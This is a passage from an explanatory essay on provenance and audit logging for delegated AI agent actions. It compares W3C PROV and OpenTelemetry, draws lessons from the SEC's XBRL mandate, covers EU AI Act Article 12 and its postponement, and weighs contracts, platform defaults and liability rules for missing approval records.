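wasAssociatedWith(payment17, purchasingAgent)
actedOnBehalfOf(purchasingAgent, clinicAgent, payment17)
actedOnBehalfOf(clinicAgent, Weber, payment17)
```

A program can follow the last two lines from the paying agent back to Weber. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes `actedOnBehalfOf` as an exact match for the delegation chain. But the relation only records that someone was responsible, not that Weber saw the order. PROV also doesn't specify who may add such a line, and Mishra and Sharad include a rule for this among those PROV would need for their purposes.

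| | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | W3C PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | name, identifier and version | `wasAssociatedWith` |
| On whose behalf | no standard field | `actedOnBehalfOf` |
| Who approved the action | no standard field | can be added as a separate activity |
| Stability | in development | standard since 2013 |
| Typical use | monitoring and debugging | research data and scientific workflows |

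Researchers have extended PROV many times, for example to cover the training of machine learning models. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) adds the interactions of AI agents in scientific workflows, after finding that earlier extensions for software agents lacked what current agents need. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes a more specific delegation field that contains the requesting agent's identity, the hash of the request in that agent's log, and the limits of the authority that agent passed on. When the request comes from another firm, a signed token should confirm those limits.

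PROV's graphs can become very large, because one task may involve dozens of tool calls and thousands of retrieved documents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that querying such a graph slows down an agent that has to wait for the answer. An auditor can wait longer, but somebody still has to record and store all the data. A research group that publishes its data has a reason to do that, because other scientists will want to know where the data came from, but the purchasing service has no such readers.

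### Financial reports in XBRL

Regulators have already made companies publish structured data that mostly helps others. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring public companies to tag their financial statements in XBRL, the eXtensible Business Reporting Language. The largest companies went first, and the rest followed by 2011. Each figure gets a tag from a shared vocabulary, along with its period and currency. If no tag fits, the company can create its own:

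```
us-gaap:Revenues             2025   USD   4,200,000
shop:TreadmillRentalIncome   2025   USD     300,000
```

A program can compare the first line across thousands of companies, but it can't compare the second line with anything unless someone works out what the shop meant.

The early filings contained many errors. Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2010), in *Does it add up?*, checked the arithmetic in the first filings of about 400 large companies and found errors in roughly a quarter. Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng (2013), in *XBRL Mandate*, counted 4,260 errors in 4,532 filings, but companies made fewer as they gained experience. Debreceny and colleagues also found, in *Flex or Break?* (2011), that 40% of the company-specific tags they examined were avoidable because they duplicated an existing tag. So a mandate got every company to publish, which OWL-S never achieved, but it couldn't make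 them all use the same terms.

The evidence on outside scrutiny is mixed. *Initial evidence on the market impact of the XBRL mandate* (Blankespoor, Miller and White, 2014) found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for the first companies to adopt XBRL, relative to others. A wider gap usually means that some traders know more than the rest, so at first the data may have helped investors who could already process it. Later results are more favourable. *Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2019) estimated that managers used accounting choices to adjust reported profits less after the mandate, with a larger decrease where companies used standard tags instead of their own. This is some of the best evidence that shared terms help outsiders to check a firm, although other changes after the financial crisis may have contributed.

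A mandate for agents' logs would start from a weaker position than the one for XBRL. Companies already had to publish audited accounts, so XBRL only added labels to figures that people could read in the same report. Anyone could catch a wrong tag by comparing it with the printed figure, but there is usually no second copy of an agent's log to check. Accountants had also spent decades defining terms such as revenue, while "approved" has no comparable definition. A company files a few reports a year, for the public, whereas an agent may take thousands of actions a day that involve customers' private data.

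The SEC limited companies' liability for honest errors during their first two years of tagging, which reduced the risk of publishing while they learned. That part of its approach would carry over well to a law on agents' logs, which could limit liability for clerical mistakes without excusing harm the agent caused.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The closest thing to such a mandate is Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring it once it is in use. This is narrower than the summary by Ojewale and colleagues, who describe logging that lets regulators verify whether a system operated as intended. Other articles require the system's provider and the organization using it to keep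 the logs they control for at least six months, but a dispute over a payment could easily start later.

Article 12 doesn't prescribe a log format or mention delegation between agents. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, any input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The last item is close to the approval field the treadmill audit needed.

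None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) records that it came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. There are now two dates:

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| stand-alone, in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
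| part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new schedule covers the sections of the Act containing Article 12. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards meant to support these rules were late. Those standards could still recommend a log format, though companies wouldn't have to use it. Article 12 would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that buys treadmills.

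The deadlines for some other EU duties did not move. *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved* (Dumbris, 2026) points to DORA, which covers the digital resilience of financial firms, and NIS2, which covers cybersecurity in essential sectors. Firms need logs to investigate and report incidents under these laws, but neither law was written to establish who authorized an AI agent's purchase.

### Mandates, contracts and platform rules

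A mandate reaches firms that would never keep audit records voluntarily, including those with the most to hide. But it works best when regulators can define what they want, and Article 12 leaves that largely open. Two firms could therefore comply with logs that nobody can combine. A detailed mandate would specify the log fields, but legislators might choose them before anyone knows which ones auditors need, and an amendment can take years.

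Contracts are quicker and more specific. The clinic could refuse to hire the purchasing service unless it agrees to record approvals and hand over the records in a dispute. But a small clinic can rarely dictate terms, and it may have no contract with a firm further down the chain. If each large customer demanded different fields, suppliers would also have to go back to maintaining a separate format for each.

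Platforms could encourage logging as search engines encouraged markup. A popular AI application could refuse to connect to agents that don't keep a standard record, or switch the record on for everyone. Defaults matter a great deal, since websites kept markup that their templates produced even after Google stopped using it. Tracing in Claude Code is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Users could turn it on with little effort, and the engineering may also come to take less time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that supporting each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, but reports tests in which a team of agents does much of the work and engineers review it.

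Relying on platforms is a problem because they have their own interests. The company that makes the application may also supply the model whose mistake the auditor is investigating, and it would choose which evidence to keep. It could also end up holding the business records of every firm that connects to it.

All three could use a rule that makes missing records expensive. Card networks already do something similar when a customer disputes a charge, since a shop that can't prove delivery will often lose. Suppose the purchasing service has to pay €10,000 in any dispute where it can't produce a record of approval. Each year there is a 10% chance of a dispute in which it was at fault and another 10% chance of one in which it wasn't. Its expected results are now:

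with a record: €1,500 − €2,000 − 0.1 × €10,000 = −€1,500

without a record: −0.2 × €10,000 = −€2,000

The service is now €500 better off keeping the record, even though the record can be used against it. But the rule also gives the service a reason to invent approvals, so the clinic would still need Weber's own signature.
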